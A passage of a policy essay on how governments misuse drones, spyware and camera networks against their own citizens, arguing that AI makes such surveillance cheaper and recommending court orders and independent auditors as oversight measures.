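Some governments will use these systems against their own people. Burkina Faso's army bought drones to fight Islamist insurgents, but Human Rights Watch found that three of its drone strikes in 2023 hit two crowded markets and a funeral, killing at least 60 civilians. Leaked documents and phone examinations indicate that Mexico's army used Pegasus spyware against people investigating the army's abuses, including a human rights defender. Uganda's government promoted a $126 million Huawei camera network as a way to fight crime, and police used it to track down people after opposition protests in 2020.

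Governments have spied on their opponents without frontier AI, but better AI would make this cheaper. A security service that once needed a hundred people to read opponents' messages could manage with a few. A country with weak courts may therefore be less safe after buying a surveillance system, even if the system works as promised. A foreign enemy can also exploit the system's records, as happened with Iran's cameras.

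Interceptors, shelters and backups are much harder to misuse than face recognition or spyware, which is another reason to buy them first. Where an army does need surveillance software, parliament can require a court order for its domestic use and have independent auditors keep the search records. Two auditors might cost $100,000 a year. A government that intends to spy on its opponents won't appoint them, so donors and suppliers should ask about the auditors before they deliver the software. Members of parliament with no specialist staff can start with a short guide to AI in defence from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on oversight of security forces.
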